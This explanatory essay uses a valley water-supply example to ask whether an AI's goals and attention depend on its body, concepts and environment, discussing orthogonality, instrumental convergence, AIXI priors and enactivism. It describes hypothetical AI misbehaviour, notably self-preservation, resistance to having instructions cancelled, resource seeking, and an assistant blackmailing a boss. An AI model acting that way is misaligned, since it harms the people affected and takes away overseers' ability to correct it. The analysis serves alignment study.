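# How an advanced AI's goals and attention depend on its body, its concepts and its environment

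## The question: what an AI values, notices and uses

The goals of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the parts of the world it keeps track of, may depend on more than its intelligence. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that they also depend on whether the AI has a body, especially one that can be harmed. Others point to the concepts it uses to describe the world, or to the fit between its goal and the environment it manages. These arguments bear on the practical worry that a powerful AI with aims unlike human ones would treat people as resources.

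That worry combines three questions. What an AI values depends on its goals, what it notices depends on where it directs its limited sensing and computing, and what it uses depends on which things its plans rely on as means. A farmer values his children, notices aphids and uses bees, and he could do any of these without the others.

### Goals and world models

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions that tend to bring about some outcomes rather than others. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into sensors that register something about the environment, a policy that maps what they register to an action, and actuators that carry out the action.

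A final goal is an outcome an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is an outcome it pursues because that outcome helps with another goal, as when someone saves money for a sailing trip. Theorists often write an agent's goals as a utility function, U, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for states the agent prefers. An idealised agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

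$$\mathrm{EU}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here P(s | a) is the agent's estimate of the probability that action a leads to state s. The estimate comes from its world model, the internal account of how its surroundings work. U represents the goal and P represents the predictions, so new information can change P, and with it the choice of action, without changing U. Engineers don't write such a function into a language model, and the formula fits one loosely at best, but the distinction between goal and prediction matters for everything that follows. An agent is indifferent to a part of the world when U has the same value whatever state that part is in.

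A world model contains representations, which are internal states that stand for objects, properties or abstractions. Its ontology is the kinds of things it represents. Two models of the same lake can differ in ontology, since one might represent water molecules and the other only a level, an inflow and an outflow. Attention here means the features of the world an agent spends its limited sensing and computing on, not the neural network component of the same name. An agent can represent something without attending to it.

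### A valley with a town in it

Suppose an AI runs a valley's water supply. It controls a reservoir's sluice gate, a treatment works and the pumps, and it reads flow meters, water-quality sensors and a weather forecast. A town of a few thousand people lies below the dam. The waterworks are the AI's managed environment, the part of the world its operators have given it to run.

This description leaves the final goal open. Let it be either the residents' health or a reservoir level between two marks. An AI with only the level as its goal is indifferent to the residents, because nothing that happens to them changes U so long as the level stays the same. Whichever goal it has, the AI uses the residents when its plan relies on something they do or supply. Every combination then describes a coherent system:

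| Values the residents? | Notices them? | Uses them? | How the AI runs the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It tracks reports of illness and asks residents to look for leaks. |
| Yes | Yes | No | It tracks reports of illness and does all the work with its own valves. |
| Yes | No | Yes | It treats all water to one safe standard and monitors only the works, while the town's steady draw keeps the pipes from going stale. |
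| Yes | No | No | It treats all water to one safe standard, monitors only the works and flushes the pipes itself. |
| No | Yes | Yes | It forecasts demand and sends appeals to save water, to hold the level. |
| No | Yes | No | It watches for anyone who might open the sluice by hand. |
| No | No | Yes | It sends surplus water down a main that its model contains only as an outlet of a certain capacity. Residents' baths and gardens take the water away. |
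| No | No | No | The town has its own wells, and the AI's model ends at the dam. |

An AI can value the residents without noticing them when no fact about them would change its best action. If one treatment standard is best for their health whatever they do, sensing them is a waste, however much their health counts in U. An AI can also pay close attention to people without valuing them, as a burglar does when studying a household.

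Using people is also different from harming them. An AI may rely on residents to report leaks, and they may be glad to do it. An AI that neither uses the town nor represents it can still flood it by opening the sluice gate after heavy rain.

### Two theses about intelligence and goals

Could a highly intelligent AI have a reservoir level as its final goal? The usual starting point is a pair of theses in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the thesis leaves open whether a goal is wise or morally defensible. His examples include an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and one that calculates decimal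 places of pi for ever. He allows some weak constraints. For example, a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complex goal.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, claims that at least one possible agent design has the goal in question, though a particular architecture may not accommodate it. If aliens paid people handsomely for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same calculation. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that its reasoning is no harder than the problem of making paperclips.

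Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a few instrumental goals would help agents with very different final goals, in many different circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's reasoning, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. For example, an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if U gives its survival no value.

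An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without having an urge to do so. Bostrom remarks that people have no "drive" to fill out a tax return, though filing one serves a great many goals. Which instrumental goals are useful also depends on the situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers, for instance, may have little need for knowledge of its own. Both theses have critics, some of whom hold that a system without a body could have no goals at all.

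### Four senses of "embodied"

That objection depends on what counts as a body, and researchers use the word very differently. *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) distinguished six notions in cognitive science alone. The broadest requires only that a system and its environment can each disturb the other's state. By that standard, a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra counts as embodied, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind. One of the narrower notions applies only to living organisms. Arguments about an AI's goals mostly rely on four senses of the word: having a location, sensing and acting, being alterable, and being mortal.

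To see how they differ, suppose the AI in charge of the valley's water is a language model, a program that learned to predict text from a vast amount of writing. It runs in a distant data centre, and tools use its output to run code, fetch readings and send commands to the pumps.

Location is the undemanding sense, requiring only that the system exist somewhere in the physical world. Ziemke points out that even chairs meet this requirement. A running model does too, and its location can matter a good deal. In March 2026, drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate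 UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that six months later the company said it could not restart several of the sites.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, would still deny that the model has a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and they argue that a computer's physical form is part of the implementation, not the computation, because a different machine could run the same program and get the same result. They are right that the result would be the same, but a program produces results only while some machine runs it, so each running copy has a physical location even though the abstract program does not.

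The sense of embodiment closest to robotics is sensing and acting. Ziemke cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that an intelligent system needs sensors and actuators to connect its representations to the world. Ziemke did not make this a separate category, because he found it hard to say what distinguishes a sensor from any other channel through which the world affects a system. Language models with tools are a concrete example of this difficulty. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) classes current language models as disembodied because their contact with the physical world runs entirely through descriptions that humans supply. This is a fair description of a model in a chat window, but not of one that reads a flow meter and opens a valve. Some robots are intermediate cases. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) describes earlier systems in which language models in the cloud reliably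 put a robot's movement commands in order, but only translated text into action, without access to the robot's own camera view. Whether a language model has a body in this sense therefore depends on its tools, which an operator can add or remove in an afternoon.

Alterability means that the agent is part of the environment and that the environment can change it. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat this as the fundamental condition of embodiment, in which the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She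 cannot hold a complete model of it, because it is larger than she is, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it.

Physically, the valley's AI is in Emmy's position, since a power cut can stop it and an engineer can retrain it. But systems differ in how much of them can be altered, and Christov-Moore and colleagues note that much of a simulated agent's design normally cannot be changed by its simulated world. Similarly, what the valley's AI reads affects its next output, but its weights, the numbers set by training, ordinarily stay fixed during use, so a flood in the valley does not change them.

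Mortality is the most demanding of the four. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal if it can enter a state in which its sensors, policy and actuators no longer function and no outside reset can bring it back. A game character that dies and reappears at the start of the level is not mortal. Language models are harder to classify. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make past models available again. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

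Whether the valley's AI can die therefore depends on what counts as the agent. Weights backed up elsewhere would survive the loss of a data centre, but a particular running process, with months of notes on the valley's leaks and habits, might not. Bostrom observes that software agents able to copy themselves or switch bodies need not place much instrumental value on any particular implementation. Engineers could also choose to build AI whose persistence is tied to the hardware it runs on, an approach called "mortal computation" that *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) discusses.

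Being able to die is also different from working to stay alive. Organisms work to stay alive through homeostasis, which keeps internal variables such as temperature and energy within the range they need to function. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) call the modelling of such internal states and drives "internal embodiment", and distinguish it from external embodiment, which is interaction with the world. A data centre's temperature is also controlled, but the cooling plant does this, and the language model need not be involved.

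### Three kinds of dependence

The claim that an AI's goals depend on its body or surroundings can mean several things. Conceptual dependence means that having a body is part of what it is to have a goal, so a system without a body could not have goals by definition. Causal dependence means that training an agent in a certain body or environment tends to give it certain goals. Instrumental dependence means that the agent's situation changes which actions are useful, so it acts differently in pursuit of the same goals.

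*What General Intelligence Requires* makes both conceptual and causal claims, though more about intelligence than about goals. Its conceptual claim is that physical limits and metabolic demands are part of what intelligence is. Its causal claim is that physical vulnerability shaped human risk-aversion and planning. The causal claim could be true even if the conceptual one is false, because traits that physical vulnerability produced in humans might arise in an AI some other way.

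Bostrom's pi-calculating AI is the standard example of instrumental dependence. It might promote human welfare for years because cooperation yields more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its conduct would change at once, with no change in its final goal. A milder example is an AI in the valley that cares only about the reservoir's level. It may ignore the town through ten wet years. In a drought, it may send out polite appeals to save water, which a resident might well mistake for concern, and then stop sending them when the rain returns.

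Each kind of claim needs different evidence. One clear example of a bodiless agent with goals would refute conceptual dependence, which is why much of that dispute is about what counts as a goal. Testing causal dependence means training similar agents in different bodies or environments and comparing what they then pursue. Testing instrumental dependence means holding the goal fixed, varying the situation, and checking whether the behaviour changes with it and reverts when the original situation is restored.

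A conceptual claim can contradict the orthogonality thesis but a causal claim cannot, because the thesis is about which designs are possible. If nothing without a body can have goals, for example, then no bodiless intelligence could calculate pi for its own sake, although an intelligence with a body still might. A causal claim could still be more useful to know, since engineers will build only a few of the possible designs and will train those in particular bodies and places.

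## Whether goals depend on having a body

Two arguments cast doubt on the orthogonality thesis by tying goals to bodies. According to the first, only organisms have goals of their own, because they must work to keep existing. According to the second, which is based on a mathematical model of an ideal agent, each body favours some goals over others.

### Having something at stake

The argument from organisms comes mainly from enactivism, a school of cognitive science whose founding book Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch published in 1991. Enactivists such as Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo describe a mind as something an organism does in its dealings with the world, and they root it in the organism's need to stay alive. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds a related view. Ma and Narayanan summarise his somatic marker theory as the claim that rational thought requires a body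 that regulates itself through homeostasis. As applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. A system has a goal of its own only if things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if it has to keep itself in existence by its own activity.
3. Present AI systems do not keep themselves in existence.
4. So present AI systems have no goals of their own.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) explain why an enactivist accepts it. An organism has to keep maintaining its own organisation, so its actions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from this need rather than from an outsider. The same need affects perception, so the organism notices whatever supports or threatens its survival and ignores much of the rest.

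A river that dries up in a drought does nothing to refill itself, whereas a thirsty animal walks to a water hole. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces this difference to autopoiesis, or self-production. A living thing is a network of processes that keeps making its own parts, and it dies if the network stops. The network needs a flow of food and energy in and waste out. A flame needs such a flow too, but does nothing to secure it. In organisms, natural selection turned this dependence into a drive to keep the flow going. On Heylighen's account, good and bad originate in what helps or hinders self-production.

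Evolution then added what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection by rejecting a harmful action before it can kill. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that could have poisoned it. A bacterium changes direction when its food gets scarcer. People have many more layers of these selectors, including social norms and the ability to imagine a future and dislike it, and can use them to choose their own goals.

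Heylighen finds nothing like this in AI. A data centre draws power and sheds heat, but its staff and equipment manage both, and the energy flow doesn't affect the model's decisions. If the power failed, he writes, the AI would stop without trying to restore it. Its answers are for someone else, and any goal it forms serves one a user gave it. He grants that language models have "acquired preferences" from human text and feedback, but denies that they have "inherent values".

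Giving the model a robot body would not change his verdict. Sensors and motors might help it connect words to things, but apart from its sensors, a robot is hard, inert material that needs only a charged battery. Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly put organisms at the extreme of embodiment, because physical events can drastically reconfigure their sensors, their actuators and the policy that connects them. The argument therefore requires a body with something like a metabolism, which is much more than the ability to sense and act that robotics provides. Heylighen allows that something non-biological might one day have a metabolism, and some researchers already propose building agents that can die.

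### Survival as one goal among others

Ma and Narayanan reject premise 2. They argue that motivation requires knowing the present state of the world and a desired one, and having some way to rank states from worse to better. A body that must survive is one source of such a ranking, but they see no reason to think it is the only one. Every intelligent agent so far has been an organism, but they point out that this doesn't show that intelligence requires one.

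Ma and Narayanan think that a goal requires more than symbols. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of an unknown language finds only more unknown words. A system that can explain symbols only with other symbols has the same difficulty, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Ma and Narayanan define grounding as the mechanism that gives symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols. A program that has learned only which symbols tend to follow others has no basis for ranking one symbol above another.

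In the valley from the opening section, "level" is grounded for the AI if a float in the reservoir changes the number the AI reads. "Too low" then refers to a real condition, which the AI can correct by closing the sluice. This doesn't require the AI to be alive, or to lose anything if the reservoir runs dry.

On this view, survival is a difficult goal that takes a long time to pursue in a changing world. Ma and Narayanan argue that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could demand just as much intelligence. They concede that AI will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a digital environment that complex is hard to build. They imagine a language model that operates on the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative human asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model looks for work it could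 sell, such as code fixes, compares the returns and expands what pays best. The human helps only when the model directly instructs them to, for example by getting past a website's check for bots. Apart from the scale of the task, most of this is familiar, as developers already give language models browsers, files for notes and the means to run code.

An enactivist can accept all of this and still object that the online agent earns money only because someone asked it to. Ma and Narayanan would agree. They consider creating new goals autonomously a human trait rather than a requirement of intelligence, and they allow that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent. The two sides are largely addressing different questions. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake if the goal is not a means to something else, whether or not the agent benefits. Ma and Narayanan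 make a good case that a bodiless system could have a final goal in that sense, but they don't try to show that anything would matter to it.

### Whose standard?

To decide whether a goal is an agent's own, Rafiee and Sutton ask whether the agent can judge how well it is doing and whether the standard it uses comes from the agent itself. They think language models fail both tests, because a model learns by imitating human text and can't evaluate its output without an external signal.

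The claim about self-evaluation seems too strong for a model with tools. After opening a valve, the valley's AI can read the flow meter and find that the valve has stuck. The meter reading is an external signal, but so is the taste of a berry. The remaining difference is where the standard for evaluation comes from. Rafiee and Sutton note that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, brings evaluation closer to the agent's own activity. But a designer usually decides what earns the reward.

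But organisms did not set their own standards either. On Heylighen's account, natural selection built the mechanism that makes a berry taste bad. An enactivist therefore needs more than the claim that an AI's standard has an outside cause. The better claim is that the animal's standard concerns its own survival. The berry is bad because it would kill the animal that tastes it, whereas a low reservoir need not affect the AI that monitors it.

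This is a real difference, but it doesn't separate the goals that people call their own from other goals. A monk who fasts, stays celibate and spends forty years copying manuscripts has goals of his own that serve neither his survival nor his reproduction. An enactivist could reply that the monk can care about manuscripts only because he is a living creature with needs. That may be true, but it would limit which systems can have goals without limiting what those goals are. An AI that had to keep itself alive could still, for example, devote its life to calculating pi.

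### Predicting behaviour

Knowing what an AI's goal is helps more in predicting what it will do than knowing whose goal it is. Stuart Armstrong gives a related example in *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis. A person with a gun to their head wants only not to be shot, but will put great effort and undiminished intelligence into whatever the gunman demands. Armstrong suggests building a program with a similar structure, in which a simple part measures progress towards some goal and punishes failure, and a clever part works to avoid the punishment. The example shows that an agent can pursue someone else's goal very competently, but it doesn't refute the enactivist, because the clever part still needs some small goal that the simple part can threaten.

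Heylighen nevertheless uses AI's lack of inherent values to predict how it will behave. He argues that the desire to dominate evolved in creatures that competed for resources, whereas people select AI for usefulness. In his view, this selection makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, so we need not worry that it will want to enslave or exterminate anyone. This is a fair reason to doubt that an AI would crave power for its own sake. But it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument that an agent would seek resources because they help it achieve its goal, whoever supplied that goal.

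Heylighen's example of a power failure is a good test. Suppose the operators tell the valley's AI to keep the water safe through a storm and give it control of a standby generator. If the forecast threatens the mains supply, a competent AI will start the generator before the power fails, because the pumps and any computer that controls them need electricity. In doing so, it will secure its own energy supply without any drive to live. Heylighen himself describes a case in which the AI chooses the means to a user's goal. An assistant asked to help someone who is about to lose their job might dig up compromising material and blackmail the boss. He expects guardrails to prevent anything so blatant, which is a claim about training, not about whether the AI is alive.

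Whether a goal is the AI's own could matter when instructions run out. An animal keeps wanting things without being asked, but Heylighen points out that a language model does nothing between inputs. Developers can close this gap by running a model in a loop, where each output becomes part of the next input, so that a single instruction covers months of work. The AI's response would show whether the goal was its own if the operators cancelled the instruction. If it treated the reservoir level only as a means of doing what they asked, it would stop. If training had made the level a final goal, it would have a reason to continue, and perhaps to prevent the cancellation. Both versions of the AI are equally lifeless but differ in what their utility functions rank highly, and premise 2 doesn't help tell them apart.

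The argument from organisms has more bearing on ethics. If nothing can go badly for a system, it can't suffer, and Heylighen concludes that current language models can't. Someone could accept this conclusion and still worry about what the models will do.

### AIXI and its reference machine

The argument that bodies favour some goals over others begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses actions to maximise its total reward over time, with each reward weighted by when it arrives.

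AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. If the shortest description of an environment ν is K(ν) bits long, its starting weight is 2 to the power of −K(ν), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI's prediction is a weighted mixture of the predictions of all these environments:

$$\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$$

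In this formula, the a's are the actions taken before step t, and the e's are the observations and rewards that followed. The term ν(…) is the probability that the environment ν would produce those results in response to those actions. As experience accumulates, environments that predicted it poorly get less weight in the mixture. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture. No real computer could run AIXI exactly, and its definition doesn't single out objects such as reservoirs or people.

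A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's weights depend on a reference machine, a general-purpose computer (a universal Turing machine) that fixes the language. For pure prediction this choice hardly matters, because changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this guarantee does not hold for an agent that acts. What such an agent learns depends on what it tries, and a bad starting assumption can stop it from ever trying the action that would correct the assumption.

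Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with what they call a dogmatic prior, which works for any policy that a computer could follow, such as never touching the sluice gate. For this policy, they define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent leaves the gate alone, but gives it zero reward forever once it touches the gate. They call this fate hell. The dogmatic prior gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture only ε/2, where ε is a small number.

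While the agent leaves the gate alone, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can tell them apart. The agent goes on assigning hell a probability of 1/(1+ε). Touching the gate brings nothing if hell is real, and an average reward of 1 at the very most if it isn't, so

$$\text{value of touching the gate}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\;<\;\varepsilon$$

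With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that touching the gate leads to hell. It will leave the gate alone as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from leaving it alone, even if opening the gate would bring far more. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the same construction can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

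Another of their priors makes AIXI indifferent between all policies if it cares about only a fixed number of steps, m. In the simplest case, with two possible actions at each step, every program on the reference machine begins with m bits that specify which of the agent's actions to reverse. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so on average the agent's choices make no difference to what it expects, and every policy is optimal.

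These results also undermine a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores an agent by its rewards across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when a different machine is used to measure simplicity. With some choice of machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

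They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but a good definition of a natural machine has been hard to find. One possible test is whether the chosen machine can imitate a standard one with only a little extra code. The dogmatic machine does well on this test, since by their bound it needs only seven extra bits when ε is 0.01. The test also assumes that someone has already chosen the standard machine. More exploration would free AIXI from its dogma, but the exploring agent they discuss must sometimes take actions that it has good reason to think disastrous.

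AIXI seeks reward in all of these proofs. In the expected utility formula, the choice of reference machine changes P, the agent's predictions, but not U. An observer might easily think the dogmatic agent values keeping the gate closed, but it keeps the gate closed because it expects less reward if it opens it.

### From reference machine to body

Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, builds on this result to reject the orthogonality thesis. His argument has five steps:

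1. AIXI's performance depends on its reference machine, and every agent similarly depends on something that interprets it.
2. This interpreter is a form of embodiment.
3. So an agent's intelligence depends on its body.
4. No body is neutral, because each is biased towards some goals.
5. So intelligence and goals are not independent, and the orthogonality thesis is false.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024) gives the reasoning behind the early steps. Bennett writes an agent's situation as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the agent pursues its goals. Results in the world depend on f₁ and f₂ together, so a claim about the intelligence of the software alone has no definite truth value until someone specifies the interpreter. He calls the habit of judging software's intelligence without considering its interpreter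 "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland.

The first problem is in step 2, because AIXI's reference machine is not the hardware that runs AIXI. AIXI uses the reference machine to measure simplicity, and a programmer who built a rough approximation of AIXI could change it without changing the laptop the program runs on. Nor is it a body in any of the four senses from the opening section, since it has no location or sensors and can't die from being badly chosen. Bennett (2025) answers in *How to Build Conscious Machines* that hardware is only one more layer in a stack, in which hardware interprets software, physics interprets hardware, and nobody knows where the stack ends. This makes the use of "body" consistent, but it also gives every running program a body. The argument then provides no special reason to expect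 a robot's goals to differ from a data centre's.

Step 4 is more persuasive. Bennett represents a body as a finite vocabulary, the set of distinctions that a system can draw about the world. The vocabulary limits which tasks the system can represent and affects how easily it can learn them. Bennett shows that the policies most likely to carry over to new cases are the least specific ones that still give the right results. Some vocabularies allow less specific policies for a given task than others. A vocabulary containing every possible distinction would suit every task, but no finite system could have one.

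A small controller in the valley might register only the water level and the position of the gate. Its operators can give it a goal about the level but not about the residents' health, because it has no state that distinguishes a healthy town from a sick one. In that sense the controller's body favours some goals over others. Anyone who wants an AI to protect people has to give it some way of representing how those people are doing.

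### Possible, likely and easy

Whether step 5 follows depends on what "independent" means. Wealth and yacht ownership aren't statistically independent, but a billionaire can still own no yacht. Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. To refute it, one would need to find an ordinary goal that no highly intelligent agent could have, whatever its body. A body that favours some goals doesn't rule out the others, because engineers can choose another body. Bennett's own abstract supports Bostrom's thesis on this point, since he writes that "every policy can be optimal if we choose the right body". If so, a designer with a strange goal in mind needs only to find the body that suits it.

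The first version of Bennett's abstract said that he was refuting the "strong" orthogonality thesis, and the second version dropped "strong". It would have been better to keep the word, because his argument counts against the view that all goals are equally easy for a given system, or equally likely to emerge from its training, but doesn't refute the weaker claim about possibility.

Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be an idiot won't stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function with a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down. A refutation would have to defeat the narrower claim he defends, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

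Armstrong's case relies partly on AIXI, which he describes as the theoretically best agent for any utility function. Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI is best only relative to a reference machine, which weakens that premise. But Armstrong needs only a very capable agent for each goal, and the existence of bad reference machines doesn't show that good ones work for only a few goals.

Armstrong then considers what follows if, as a critic would claim, there is a goal G that no efficient real-world AI could have. A being with unlimited intelligence and resources that had goal G would have to fail if it tried to design such an AI. A human society that spent a million years on the project would also have to fail, and no training or evolution could produce such an AI by luck. Armstrong finds these implications extraordinary, so he places the burden on the critic to name a G and explain the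 failure, which seems reasonable.

He also distinguishes two ways the thesis might fail for superintelligent AI that humans build: incompleteness, where some goals are out of reach, and convergence, where every such AI ends up with one of a small set of goals. Bennett's reasoning could support a form of incompleteness, because some goals might be out of reach if all the bodies we can build lacked the same distinctions. But the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI will turn out to be kind depends on convergence, and his reasoning gives no reason to expect that, let alone convergence on concern for people.

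Heylighen's own case against the orthogonality thesis also fails to rule out strange goals. He argues that an intelligence without values would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 options at each of 60 turns would face 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. The open world has far more possibilities, and artificial intelligence researchers call the difficulty of ignoring the irrelevant ones the frame problem. Heylighen draws on the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who, with the biologist Johannes Jaeger and others, treats recognising what is relevant as a requirement for any intelligence that has to cope with the real world. Organisms recognise relevance through values that mark some things as worth noticing. Language models do it by predicting plausible continuations of human text, and according to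 Heylighen they absorb human values in the process. For example, a model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly complete the sentence with a condemnation.

The chess example doesn't fully support his argument. Chess programs play superbly without examining every game, and they guide their search by estimating which positions lead to a win. That estimate filters for relevance, and it has nothing to do with being good to anyone. An AI whose goal is a certain reservoir level would likewise need to know what is relevant to that level. Real agents need such a filter, but it can select for relevance to almost any goal.

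Heylighen's argument about language models is stronger, because a system that learns facts and norms of behaviour from the same text may not easily retain the facts without the norms. But the argument only covers how one kind of AI acquires its tendencies. He also underestimates how much wrongdoing the text describes. He thinks it is highly unlikely to include plans for murder or embezzlement, but novels, histories and court reports contain many. His own account also includes users who bypass guardrails and chatbots that encourage suicidal thinking. Training on human writing may make decent behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it.

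### What human bodies want

The idea that a body comes with goals is almost literally true of people. The human body keeps blood sugar, temperature and blood acidity within narrow ranges, and it fights infections that the person never notices. Most of this happens without any conscious aim. People cannot tell what their hormones are doing by introspection, which is one reason endocrinology took so long to develop.

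This makes it harder to give an AI human values. Developers usually try to learn these values from what people say and choose, which reveals what their brains can express. If the body has values as well, the AI could satisfy every stated preference and still miss much of what keeps people alive. A self-driving car that can't avoid a crash needs data on which impacts break which bones, and perhaps on which passenger has just had a hip replaced, as well as the fact that its passengers would rather live. A pianist might gladly accept a worse leg injury to save her hands.

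It is less clear that the body's regulation should count as valuing. If holding a variable within a range were enough, a thermostat would have values too. The body's regulation can also work against what the person wants. After a kidney transplant, the patient's immune system may attack the organ that is keeping the patient alive, so doctors give drugs to suppress the immune response. An AI that gave the immune system's "preference" the same weight as the patient's would be dangerous.

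Most of these bodily facts seem to belong in an AI's world model rather than its utility function, as things it has to know to serve a person's health. Either way, people leave a lot out when they say what they want, partly because their bodies have always dealt with it for them. An AI in charge of a water supply would therefore need to know what lead does to a child's brain, even if nobody in the town had thought to mention it.

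## Whether a vulnerable body would make an AI care about people

An AI could know what lead does to a child's brain and still have no reason to keep lead out of the water. Some researchers think that a body that can be harmed would give it a reason. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed machines that regulate their own internal state, as organisms do, and have self-preservation as a "meta-goal". They hoped such machines might care about what they did. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they suggested soft robots that could sense a cut in their own skin and would follow two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Man and Damasio expected ethical behaviour from a robot with "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others", but a designer would have to add that link separately.

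Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, go further and argue that care can arise from vulnerability without anyone imposing it as a value. Their argument rests only on a causal claim about what a body that can die would lead an agent to do. It doesn't require the enactivist claim that a system without a body has no goals.

### From decay to concern

The argument starts with the agent's own fragility and ends with other agents:

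1. The agent is part of its environment, so events there can damage it.
2. Unless it works against the drift, it moves towards terminal states, from which it can't recover.
3. An agent that lasts must therefore have a homeostatic drive to avoid those states.
4. In an unpredictable world, the best way to avoid them for a long time is to keep many options open.
5. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so the agent needs good models of what they can and will do.
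6. Where agents depend on one another enough, protecting the others' ability to act protects the agent's own options, so it comes to protect them.

Steps 1 and 2 are true of any physical machine, but step 3 doesn't follow for an AI, because technicians can do the maintenance. Engineers would have to build the drive and leave the machine some of the maintenance. Christov-Moore and colleagues also qualify step 6, writing that care "can" emerge and that cooperation widens everyone's options in "sufficiently interdependent" settings.

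They describe two ways an agent could come to care about others. The first is instrumental, where the agent helps others because it will need them. In the second, the agent's sense of self expands to include them. On their account, no fixed boundary separates an agent from its surroundings, and the agent treats whatever it can predict and coordinate with as part of itself. A reliable partner might then come to count as part of the agent, as its own arm does. Self-expansion might therefore lead an AI to value people, which it doesn't do if it helps them only as a means.

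### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave the homeostatic drive a mathematical form. They defined drive, D, as the distance between an animal's internal state and its set points, such as a healthy temperature. Reward, r, is the amount by which the drive falls:

$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_{i}|h_i^*-h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}\qquad r=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

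Here H is the whole internal state, hᵢ is the current value of one variable and hᵢ* is its set point. The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises. If both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between the current state and the set points.

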